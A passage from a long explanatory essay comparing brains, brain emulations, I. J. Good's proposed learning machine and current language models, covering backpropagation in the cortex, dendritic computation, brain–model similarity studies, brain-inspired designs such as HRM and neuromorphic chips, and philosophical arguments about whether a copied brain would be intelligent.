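| Gradient step | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.15 |

Only the gradient step reduces the error, because only it uses the correct output. If the correct output had been 1, all three rules would have pushed the weight in the right direction, but Good's and Hebb's rules would have done so by luck. A reward signal could block or reverse a change that turned out badly, but Good left the details open.

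The gradient also shows how the activity of units further back should have changed. Suppose the input of 1 came from an earlier unit. That unit's share of the error is the error signal times the weight between them, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it should have been less active. If the weight had been −0.5, its share would have been −0.3, and it should have been more active. Backpropagation repeats this multiplication through every layer, so each of Llama's 405 billion weights gets its own correction.

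### Brain, emulation, Good's machine and language model

| | Brain | Emulation | Good's machine | Language model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the wiring | Genes, growth and experience | Copied from a brain | Partly random, with a layout based on the cortex | Engineers' design, with random starting weights |
| Signals | Spikes and chemicals | Simulated spikes, perhaps chemicals | Pulses, perhaps sent by radio | Numbers, passed from layer to layer |
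| Learning rule | Not fully known | Must match the brain's | Chance steps and reinforcement | Backpropagation from prediction errors and rewards |
| Learning after deployment | Continuous | Continuous, if the copied rules are right | Continuous | Usually none in the weights; new information goes into the context |
| Memory | Synapses and continuing activity | The same, simulated | Synapses, subassemblies, a computer and film | Weights, context and outside files |
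| Body | Yes | Simulated or robotic | Sensors and artificial limbs | Not needed |
| Training data | Under 100 million words by about age 13, plus all other experience | The original's experience | Lessons from a human teacher | Trillions of words, often images too |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 30 megawatts on El Capitan, if spikes are enough | No estimate | Gigawatt-hours to train; under a watt-hour for a typical short reply |

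**Wiring.** The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. Specifying the target of each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, among 86 billion neurons, would take about 600,000 times as many bits. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on an online forum, uses this kind of limit to argue that genes lay out large modules and learning machinery, and that the rest develops through experience. It cites an experiment in which researchers redirected signals from a ferret's eyes to its auditory cortex, which then developed much like visual cortex. Although the genome can't list every connection in a large brain, a lot of skill can still be inborn, because a short set of rules can build a complicated circuit. A foal, for example, walks within hours of birth. A language model starts with much less built in, unless one counts the choices its engineers made.

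**Data.** Llama was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a child hears by age 13. The comparison is a little unfair, because children also see and touch things. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second to the brain. At that rate, two eyes would send about 140 terabytes over a child's first four years, roughly twice the size of Llama's training text. But much of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently. Brains therefore seem to learn far more from each sentence than Llama does, though nobody knows quite how.

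**Learning after deployment.** If someone tells a language model their name, the name stays in the context, which is the text the model can use during that conversation. The weights usually don't change, so a new conversation starts without the name unless the software saved a note. Engineers could update the weights after every conversation, but new training can damage what a network learned earlier. Good made synaptic changes rare in his design, partly to avoid a similar danger.

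A language model's context also partly serves as the short-term memory Good described. Good considered an attention span of about 20 successive thoughts essential for intelligence, and suspected that a somewhat longer one would improve on the brain. Many language models can attend to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

**Power.** Meta reported that training Llama took 30.84 million hours of processor time at up to 700 watts, or about 21.6 gigawatt-hours before cooling. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in 30 years, so the training used as much energy as 4,100 brains would over that period. DeepSeek reported less than a tenth as many processor-hours for its V3 model. Once trained, a model can serve millions of people, while each brain has to learn for itself. Google estimated in 2025 that a median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run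 a brain for 43 seconds, which is less time than many people would need to write the reply. Long reasoning tasks use far more energy.

### How much of this did Good foresee?

Good's best prediction was that designers could leave most of semantics to a large neural net. The makers of language models have done so, without first having to invent a canonical language or a theory of what words mean.

Good also anticipated that the machine would have to work out some links between words for itself, such as the one between "ferry" and "fare", because he thought nobody could collect enough text to measure the association between every pair of 30,000 words by counting. Language models can infer such links because they learn similar vectors for words that occur in similar surroundings. Counting pairs is now practical, since Llama's training text has about 26,000 words for each of the 450 million pairs.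 But there are 7 × 10^26 possible sequences of six words, so a machine that only counted would still fail on most sentences.

Good's account of reciting pi is close to next-token prediction with a context of six digits. A transformer has a separate vector for each position, so it can keep track of repeated digits, which Good's subassemblies could not do.

Good was right about parallel hardware too. Meta used up to 16,000 graphics processors to train Llama, each doing thousands of calculations at once. But these chips multiply large tables of numbers, one layer after another, instead of having a physical component for each unit, so Good's radio transmitters would be unnecessary.

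Language models also spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts, much as Good expected of neurons. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to find recurring patterns in the activity of one of the company's models. It found millions, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened that pattern, the model mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions. This is a bit like making a mouse freeze by activating tagged neurons. On average, fewer than 300 of up to 34 million patterns were active at any token. That is a much smaller fraction than Good's one-thirtieth, although he was counting neurons, not patterns.

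Much of the rest of Good's proposal does not match today's deep-learning systems. Transformers have no assemblies that tire after half a second, and no central region that damps the others. Reinforcement comes mostly after the model has learned language, whereas Good expected it to teach the language. He also expected the machine to struggle with objects and sounds, as a baby does, before it could do anything intellectual. Language models learned to write essays without going through that stage.

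### Does the brain use something like backpropagation?

Backpropagation in its usual form would be hard to run on neurons, though the brain may have some way to give each connection its own correction. Calculating the blame of 0.3 in the example above requires sending the error backwards and multiplying it by the strength of a synapse that carries signals only forwards. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. An artificial net also pauses its forward calculation while the errors travel back, which a brain can't do.

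Theorists have found ways round both difficulties. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a net can learn even if its backward connections have fixed random strengths, because the forward weights gradually come to match them, though this works much less well on hard image tasks. In *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, the backward connections of a simulated cortical circuit also learned suitable strengths, and the circuit did about as well as one that copied the forward weights exactly and better than one with random feedback. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) represent errors with separate neurons from those that represent what the animal perceives.

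*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) describes a theory in which the brain first predicts an outcome and then receives the actual one. Each neuron's error is the change in its activity between the two, so the theory needs no separate error neurons. Suppose a neuron that represents the prediction has an activity of 0.4, and the outcome raises it to 0.9. Feedback from this neuron raises an earlier one from 0.6 to 0.7. The earlier neuron's change of 0.1 approximates the correction that backpropagation would give it. The theory requires synapses to respond to changes in activity over time, and *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* describes its results as a first step in testing whether they do.

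All this establishes that brains could do something like backpropagation. The best evidence that they send neuron-specific teaching signals comes from *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), which *Nature* published in February 2026. Researchers normally don't know which neurons should become more active for an animal to do better at a task, so the team designed a task in which they did. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and used their activity to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away. Six mice learned to control the pattern, mainly by quietening the second group.

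The researchers compared the signals near each neuron's cell body with those further out in its dendrites. When the pattern was approaching the target, the dendrites of helpful neurons were more active than expected from the activity of their cell bodies, and those of harmful neurons were less active. When the pattern moved away, these differences reversed. A single reward signal sent to the whole area would have affected both groups alike. Mark Harnett, who led the work, explains in the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* that learning from broadcast signals such as dopamine works but is inefficient, because every neuron gets the same message.

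When the researchers then activated inhibitory neurons that act on the dendrites, the specific signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. This suggests that the signals matter, although inhibiting dendrites could have disrupted learning in some other way. Another reason not to call the signals backpropagation is that they followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas ordinary backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also don't know where the signals come from, or whether they change synapses or only help the mouse from moment to moment.

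An experiment published in September 2026 makes that second possibility more serious. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata associated with action*, trained mice to lick a left or right spout on cue, then moved both spouts to the right. On trials that called for the right spout, the share in which mice aimed right but hit the left spout rose from 6 to 42 per cent. The mice corrected only some of these errors, and the extra activity in their dendrites accompanied the corrections rather than errors in general. This activity came from a different part of the cortex than Francioni's signals, but a mouse turning a pattern towards a target is also correcting itself, so some of those signals might have a similar explanation.

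Other parts of the brain may learn by node perturbation, which doesn't require errors to travel backwards. A neuron's activity varies a little at random, and if the result is better than expected, the synapses that were active at the time change to make that variation more likely. Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, looked for the wiring this would require in a part of the songbird brain involved in learning songs. A model had predicted that the axons carrying random variation would connect to a different part of the dendrite than those carrying the timing of the song, and electron microscope images confirmed this prediction. The method is slow in large nets because when thousands of neurons vary at once, the reward gives little information about any one of them.

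Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in people in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*. They calculated the corrections that backpropagation would send through a vision model called DINOv3, and checked when and where these matched the brain's response to the same pictures. If the brain worked like the model, corrections for the deepest layer should appear first, in higher visual areas, and those for earlier layers should follow. Instead, the corrections for all layers matched best at the same moment, and those for deep layers fitted early visual areas better. This counts against the brain running the same algorithm on the same task. But people looking at pictures may be learning very little, and their brains may be predicting something different from what DINOv3 predicts.

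Together, the experiments make it likely that some cortical neurons receive individual feedback, which is more than Good's rule allowed for. They do not show that the brain calculates a gradient.

### How many artificial units does it take to imitate one neuron?

Brains and language models also differ in their basic parts. An artificial unit first adds up its inputs. A neuron's dendrites can produce their own electrical spikes, so inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

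A simple task called XOR shows the difference: a neuron should fire only if exactly one of two inputs is on. A threshold unit can't do this. It must stay silent without input, so its threshold θ is above zero. It must fire for each input alone, so both weights are at least θ. With both inputs on, the sum is then at least 2θ, and the unit fires when it shouldn't. *Local processors*, a review, cites evidence that a single branch of a human dendrite can perform XOR. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, this is because some dendritic spikes are strongest when the input is just enough to set them off and weaker when there is more.

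The same review describes earlier work by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel, who found in 2003 that an artificial net needs at least two layers to predict a neuron's average firing rate. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, took on the harder task of predicting the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron with precise timing. This took a net of five to eight layers. According to *Functional Connectome* (2022), the best net had seven hidden layers of 128 units each. Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which help dendrites produce spikes. Without them, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

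Human neurons may be even harder for artificial neural nets to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reports that nets of every depth tested were worse at imitating a simulated human neuron than a simulated rat neuron of the same kind. The human neuron could produce about 25 independent dendritic spikes at once, compared with 14 in the rat neuron.

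At 896 units per neuron, imitating the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would take about 14 trillion units, which happens to be close to the ten trillion components that Good allowed for a carelessly designed machine. But this number measures how hard it is to imitate a neuron exactly, and an intelligent machine may not need to do that, because some of what a neuron does may be noise. All these nets were also fitted to simulated neurons, which may be simpler or more complicated than real ones.

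In *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*, Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues (2026) recorded from neurons in living mice and found that a single isolated input barely reached the cell body, while several together had a measurable effect. This fits the idea that dendrites combine inputs before the cell body receives them. Very small weights would also explain part of this result.

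### Do trained nets come to resemble brains anyway?

Two systems can learn by different rules, from different parts, and still end up with similar contents. Researchers usually test for this with an encoding model. They show people thousands of pictures while recording their brain activity, then run the same pictures through an artificial net and save the activity of its units. For each place in the brain, a program looks for weights W that best turn the net's activity X into the recorded activity Y:

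minimise ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalizes large weights, which would fit noise. The program then uses the fitted weights to predict the brain's response to new pictures, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses.

Scores are often low because recordings are noisy. In the study by Raugel and colleagues, predictions of the brain's magnetic signals peaked at a correlation of about 0.08, which means they explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. Many researchers therefore report a model's score as a share of the explainable variation, the part that recurs when someone sees the same picture twice. If a model accounts for 9 per cent of the variation and 18 per cent recurs, its score is half.

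Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues reported in 2014 that, by this measure, a net they hadn't trained on any brain data could explain about half the response of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys. Nets that were better at recognising objects also tended to predict the neurons better, and middle layers fitted an area halfway along the visual pathway. Raugel and colleagues found a similar order in people. Early layers of DINOv3 best matched areas near the start of the pathway, and later layers best matched areas further along and later responses. The relationship was modest, with a correlation of 0.35 between a brain area's distance from the start and the depth of the layer that best matched it.

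The results for language looked even better. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading and listening. The best transformers explained nearly all the explainable variation in some of the data, and models that predicted the next word more accurately also matched the recordings better. The next year Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported recordings from electrodes in the brains of nine patients listening to a half-hour podcast. Some of the activity before a word began carried information about which word was coming, as if the brain were predicting it too.

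In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the data from the 2021 study and found much simpler explanations for its results. Blood flow changes slowly, so brain scans taken a few seconds apart look alike. The earlier analysis had split neighbouring sentences between the fitting and testing data, so a program could do well using only information about which sentences were close together. A feature containing only this information beat the language models. With a fairer split, the length of a sentence, its position in the passage and fixed vectors for its words accounted for most of what a trained model could predict. Untrained models, which had scored surprisingly well, predicted nothing beyond what length and position already did.

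A net and the brain may well both keep track of sentence length, but that is a very small similarity. Researchers can correct for it by fitting such simple features first. If these explain 30 per cent of the variation and adding the language model raises this to 36 per cent, the model has added only six points. For at least some data, the model still adds something after this correction. In a stronger test in 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to pick new sentences that should strongly excite or quieten the brain's language areas. The sentences worked as predicted in people whose scans the researchers had not used to fit the model. Such a model has learned something real about what drives these areas, though the features involved might still be fairly simple, such as how unusual a sentence is.

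Vision models have a similar problem. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared more than 200 of them and found that nets with very different designs predicted brain activity about equally well. A good score therefore doesn't show which design is more like the brain. Raugel's study shows even more clearly that good predictions don't establish a shared mechanism. The corrections from backpropagation also predicted brain activity, and explained some of it that ordinary activity in the net did not, even though their timing and location contradicted the theory that the brain uses them.

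Training matters for the vision results, since Raugel and colleagues found that the scores rose steadily as DINOv3 learned. Brains and nets that handle the same pictures probably come to pick out some of the same features, but they may use them differently. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and nets a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. People called it a cat, while the standard nets of the time mostly called it an elephant. The gap has since narrowed. By 2023 a much larger Google model classified images by shape about 87 per cent of the time in this kind of test, compared with about 96 per cent for people.

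## Has knowledge of the brain helped to build more capable AI?

Good believed that people would have to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could design an ultraintelligent machine. Nobody has built one, so his premise has not been tested directly. But if he was right, AI should have become more capable as its designers learned more about brains or minds. This is a stronger claim than saying that AI's early ideas came from the brain, or that the brain is still a source of useful ones. Both of those could be true even if engineers can now do without neuroscience.

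### Where four ideas came from

Knowledge of the brain contributed most to the perceptron. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a unit with a threshold, and Rosenblatt based the perceptron on their work and Hebb's. But his learning rule could adjust only one layer of weights, which is not enough even to compute XOR. Backpropagation, which came from mathematics, removed this limit. Seppo Linnainmaa published its modern form in 1970 as a way to calculate how rounding errors build up in a computer program.

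Convolutional nets, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, came partly from research on the brain. From 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at one place and angle, while others respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a net in 1980 with layers modelled on these two kinds of cell, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar net to read handwritten postcodes.

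Suppose a layer of 10,000 units processes an image of 100 by 100 pixels. If every unit takes input from every pixel, the layer has 100 million weights. If each unit takes input only from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, much as each neuron early in the visual pathway responds to a small part of the visual field, the layer has 250,000 weights. If all the units also share the same weights, it has 25. Neurons don't share weights, since each has its own synapses, but sharing lets a net that has learned to detect an edge in one corner detect it anywhere in the image.

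Copying more of the visual system did not help. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes HMAX, a model of vision from the late 1990s with a fixed hierarchy and built-in edge detectors. Convolutional nets that learned their own detectors performed far better. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained a transformer to recognise images without convolution. With 1.3 million training images it did slightly worse than convolutional nets of similar size, but with 300 million it did better, which suggests that convolution, the structure borrowed from the cortex, had mainly been a substitute for data.

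In experience replay, a program stores what has happened to it and trains on random samples from the store. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used this method in 2015 to train a net to play Atari games. Successive screens look alike, so a net that trains on them in order tends to forget other situations. When the team switched replay off, the score in the game Breakout fell from 317 to 10.

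DeepMind's team compared experience replay to replay in the hippocampus. According to a theory from 1995, the hippocampus learns quickly and replays events to the cortex, which learns slowly. Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence* reports that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis expected an extended version of this theory to keep guiding research on general AI. Neuroscience may have encouraged DeepMind to use experience replay, but Long-Ji Lin had already used it in simulated agents by 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton reported replay in sleeping rats.

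With reward prediction, the influence ran mostly the other way. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked on it in the 1980s, starting from experiments on how animals learn to expect food, not from recordings of neurons. Their program predicts the future reward V from each situation and learns from its error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. At first the light predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, V is 1 once the light is on, so the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. The light, which is still unexpected, now produces the error of 1. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

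In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz found the same pattern in monkeys. Their dopamine neurons first fired when the monkeys received juice. After training, the neurons fired at the signal that preceded the juice instead, and they paused when the juice did not come. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague connected these recordings to Sutton's algorithm in a 1997 paper, so AI research gave neuroscientists an explanation for results that would otherwise have been puzzling.

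These histories support the claim that some early ideas in AI came from knowledge of the brain. They also give some support to the other half of Good's premise, because reward prediction came partly from studying how animals learn. None of the four ideas required a theory of how a whole brain works.

### Neuroscience or computing power?

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI would benefit from a better understanding of biological brains, and regret that the two fields had drifted apart. They think neuroscience can suggest new algorithms and also support existing ones, since a method that the brain turns out to use is more likely to be worth developing further. For example, Will Dabney and colleagues found in 2020 that dopamine neurons in mice seem to predict a range of possible rewards rather than a single average, as an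 AI algorithm from 2017 already did. The finding was a reason for confidence in the algorithm, but did not make it work any better.

Anthony Zador and colleagues made a more ambitious case in 2023. They pointed out that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve ways of moving through the world and dealing with surprises, and that AI is much worse at this than at language or chess. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. The gap is real, but neuroscience may not be the best way to close it. Engineers have taught robots to walk over rough ground mainly by training them in simulations.

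Sutton reached the opposite conclusion in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later limits progress, and that general methods that can use more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually perform better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Sutton was warning against building in the contents of minds, and his own work on reward prediction drew on animal psychology, so his argument allows for borrowing a general learning method from the brain.

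In *AI and Neuroscience*, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) acknowledged that people usually credit AI's progress to new statistical methods and faster computers, but said that neuroscience's contribution had been overlooked. Progress since 2020 fits Sutton's account better. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion weights instead of 1.5 billion. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that between 60 and 95 per cent of the recent improvement in language models came from more computing. The most important improvement in design over that period was the transformer, which came from work on machine translation. Its "attention" calculation has a name from psychology but did not come from measurements of the brain.

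Reward prediction is an exception. Many companies have trained language models on human preferences using a second net that predicts how much reward an answer will earn. But DeepSeek's method compares several answers to the same question instead of using that net.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Scaling could have won because companies spent so much more on it. A fairer test of neuroscience is whether a brain-inspired design does better than an ordinary one with the same resources. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a good case because outsiders have examined its parts. Its makers, who founded the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, developed it at a brain laboratory at Tsinghua University and believe it can surpass transformers, according to Fortune (2025).

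Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took three principles from the brain: higher areas handle more abstract information, they work more slowly than lower areas, and feedback loops let the brain refine a result. HRM has a fast module with state L and a slow module with state H. For an input x, it repeats two steps:

L ← f(L, H, x), several times

H ← g(H, L), once

After a few of these cycles, the program reads an answer from H. It can then run both states through the whole process again, up to 16 times in all. Wang and colleagues note that the two modules do not correspond to particular rhythms in the brain.

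HRM has only 27 million weights, but Wang and colleagues reported that it solved 40.3 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5 per cent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, then tried HRM on hidden puzzles and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32 per cent of the hidden puzzles, which the foundation considered impressive for such a small model, and 2 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

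The foundation also changed one part of the system at a time, using the public puzzles:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Let the model refine its answer once instead of not at all | 13 points higher |
| Go from one pass to eight | Score doubles |
| Train only on examples from the 400 tasks in the test | 31 per cent instead of 41 |
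| Train on 30 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Within 4 per cent of the best score |

The two-speed hierarchy, the most distinctive part of the design, contributed little. It may have added even less than five points, because HRM used more computation than the transformer. Most of the score came from repeated refinement and from training on altered copies of the test tasks' examples. Refinement through feedback was one of Wang and colleagues' three principles, but the Universal Transformer had used a similar loop years earlier, and programmers hardly need neuroscience to think of repeating a calculation.

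HRM is also larger than the figure of 27 million weights suggests, because it learns a separate label for every altered version of every puzzle. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) count about 449 million additional weights for these labels in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*. The extra weights do not make the model slow, because it uses only one label at a time, but it cannot attempt a puzzle whose label it has not trained on.

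Later work supports ARC Prize's conclusion about the hierarchy. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a transformer with a loop but no hierarchy solved slightly more hard Sudoku puzzles than HRM did, while models that did not refine their answers did much worse. HRM's modules also did not keep to their supposed roles, as the slow module held the developing solution in Sudoku but the fast one held it in mazes. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Tiny Recursive Model, which uses one small network for both roles, scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million weights, not counting its labels.

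### A language model with two speeds

The strongest evidence in 2026 for a brain-inspired design comes from Sapient's attempt to apply the same idea to language. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a billion weights, trained for 46 hours on 16 graphics processors at a cost of about $1,500. The model scored 60.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing would score 25 per cent. Meta's Llama 3.2, with three billion weights, scored 58.0 per cent after training on about 150 times as much text.

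Most of this efficiency did not come from the brain. Wang and colleagues trained only on questions and answers, adjusted the weights only for errors in the answers, and let the model read each question in both directions. They tested these changes separately, with the same amount of computation each time:

| Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts questions and answers | 40.6 |
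| Transformer that predicts only answers | 47.7 |
| The same, reading questions in both directions | 53.2 |
| The same training, with the HRM design | 60.7 |

The HRM design supplied 7.6 of the 20.2 points. A transformer with three billion weights and about the same training computation reached 56.7, which cuts the advantage to four points. But HRM-Text also beat two other designs with loops. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, it scored 82.2 per cent, compared with 76.2 and 79.9 for the other two. The two-speed structure therefore seems to have helped here, unlike in the puzzles.

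These are the company's own figures, and it has not tried the design above a billion weights. The comparison with Llama is also too generous to HRM-Text, because some of the training questions and answers came from much larger models, whose computing costs are not included in the $1,500, and some came from collections that resemble the tests. The comparisons between designs are more convincing because every model was trained on the same data. HRM-Text is a promising small model, and if independent researchers can reproduce those results at a larger scale, it will be a good example of neuroscience supplying a useful idea today.

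### Language models that use spikes

Other researchers copy the way neurons signal by building spiking nets, whose units fire much like the neurons in Shiu's fly model. Units that stay silent need little or no calculation. Because spikes are all-or-nothing, a unit that receives one can add the connection's weight without multiplying it first.

Mark Horowitz's 2014 estimates imply that, on one older type of chip, a multiplication and an addition together take about 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an addition alone takes 0.9. If a spiking unit runs for four time steps and fires in a fifth of them, each connection needs 0.8 additions on average, which take 0.72 picojoules, less than a sixth of the energy of a multiplication and an addition. But fetching a weight from a separate memory chip takes about 640 picojoules, so the saving hardly matters unless the weights are stored next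 to the units that use them.

In 2023 Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues trained SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with 216 million weights. They estimated that, on suitable hardware, it would need about a twentieth as many operations as a comparable model. In 2025 a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences released the much larger SpikingBrain. They started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5, an ordinary transformer with about seven billion weights, changed its attention mechanism, made its units spike, and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens. The resulting model kept roughly 90 per cent of Qwen's performance.

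SpikingBrain began its reply to a text of four million tokens more than 100 times faster than Qwen. The speedup came from the form of attention that needs less computation, running on ordinary graphics processors. The team calculated the energy savings from spikes but did not measure them on a spiking chip. SpikingBrain also got most of its knowledge from a transformer, so it is better evidence that spikes can preserve an existing ability than that they can create a new one.

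### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips are designed to work more like nervous systems, usually with spiking units and memory close to the circuits that use it. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 chips and uses up to 2,600 watts. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, announced in 2025, has about two billion neurons and uses about 2,000 watts.

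Neuron counts are a poor guide to ability, because these artificial neurons are far simpler than real ones and someone still has to train them. They also use more power than the brain's neurons. At full power, Hala Point uses about 2.3 millionths of a watt per neuron, nearly 10,000 times as much as the human brain.

Comparisons on the same task are more informative:

| Chip | Neurons per chip | Task | Result |
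|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi (tested 2019) | About 130,000 | Recognise a spoken phrase | 0.27 thousandths of a joule per attempt, against 29.8 for a graphics processor, 6.3 for an ordinary processor and 1.5 for a small AI chip |
| IBM NorthPole (2023) | None that spike | Recognise objects in images | 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics processor made with similar technology |
| Intel Loihi 2 (2025) | Up to a million | Run a language model with 370 million weights | Up to three times as fast as transformers on a small graphics processor, with half the energy |

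In the speech test, Peter Blouw and colleagues gave each machine one recording at a time. Testing this way suits a device that listens for a command, but graphics processors are much more efficient when they handle many inputs together. The small AI chip is the fairer comparison, and Loihi's advantage over it was about fivefold. The Loihi 2 result is preliminary and compares different language models on the two machines, so some of the gain may come from the model.

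Intel's researchers reviewed their own results in 2021 and found little if any benefit from running ordinary deep-learning nets on Loihi. Loihi did much better on some problems suited to spikes, such as certain kinds of search. NorthPole suggests that spikes may not be the most useful feature of the brain to copy. It performs ordinary arithmetic but keeps all its weights on the chip, much as a brain stores memories in the synapses that carry its signals.

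These chips could make AI cheaper to run, especially in small devices, so neuroscience is still useful to engineers. But in none of these comparisons did the chips do something that ordinary hardware can't. The evidence that neuroscience now makes AI more capable, and not just more efficient, is much weaker and comes largely from small models such as HRM-Text.

### Did the designers need to understand the brain?

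Developers built the most capable language models without waiting for a theory of the brain. Neuroscientists still disagree about how the cortex learns and holds a thought, yet the models have kept improving. The evidence is against Good's premise that designers need to understand more about the brain, at least for systems as capable as today's.

His alternative, that they might need to understand more about thought, is harder to judge. Language models learn from an enormous record of human thinking, and engineers have learned a lot about which examples and rewards improve reasoning. But engineers did not need to understand how people reason before they could train a model to do it. In his IBM lecture, Good had similarly suggested that random connections might solve some design problems "by simply evading them". Training on trillions of words has avoided far more of these problems than he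 expected.

A machine that far surpasses people might still need something that only neuroscience can supply. Brains learn language from much less text than language models do, and they keep learning without losing most of what they know, so a missing principle would most likely concern one of these abilities. A breakthrough there would show that neuroscience was necessary, rather than just useful, only if other methods had failed to achieve the same thing. Convolutional networks, whose structure was borrowed from the brain, once seemed to show this, but a transformer trained on enough images later worked without that structure.

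## Would a copied brain be superintelligent, and would it come first?

An accurate copy of a human brain would contain whatever lets people learn language from so little text, even if nobody knew what that was. But to become Good's ultraintelligent machine, the copy would first have to be as intelligent as a person, and someone would then have to make it far more intelligent than any person. The case for the first step is much stronger than for the second.

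### Would the copy be intelligent?

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues for the first step from three premises. The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws. The second is that people will be able to emulate it within centuries. The third is that an emulation will behave roughly as a person does, so it will be at least as intelligent as an average human.

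Some philosophers deny that a computer could do this. In 1961 J. R. Lucas appealed to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas argued that a person can see that the statement is true, so the person's mind can't be a set of rules. But the person would need to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could check this for rules as complicated as a brain's. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, though there is little evidence for this. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes. If Penrose is right, artificial intelligence would therefore still be possible, but emulating a brain on an ordinary computer would not.

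Ari Schulman raised a more practical objection in The New Atlantis in 2009. A program runs the same way on many different chips because engineers designed the chips so that their physical details don't affect it. Nobody designed the brain, so it may not have a level below which the details stop mattering. A physicist replied in the comments that computers can simulate jet engines, which aren't computers either. He is right that the brain doesn't have to be a computer for a simulation to work, but his reply leaves open how much detail the simulation needs. This is the same problem of scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom raised.

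John Searle accepted in 1980 that a computer might behave like a person, but denied that it would understand anything. He imagined a person in a room who speaks no Chinese but answers Chinese questions well by following a rulebook, without understanding the answers. Chalmers thinks a copy of the brain's internal organisation would have a mind, but for this argument he measures intelligence only by behaviour. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) similarly point out that a chess program plays well without being conscious. This seems right. If an emulated physicist could do new physics, the physics would be just as useful either way, though people would still need to ask whether the emulation was conscious before deciding how to treat it.

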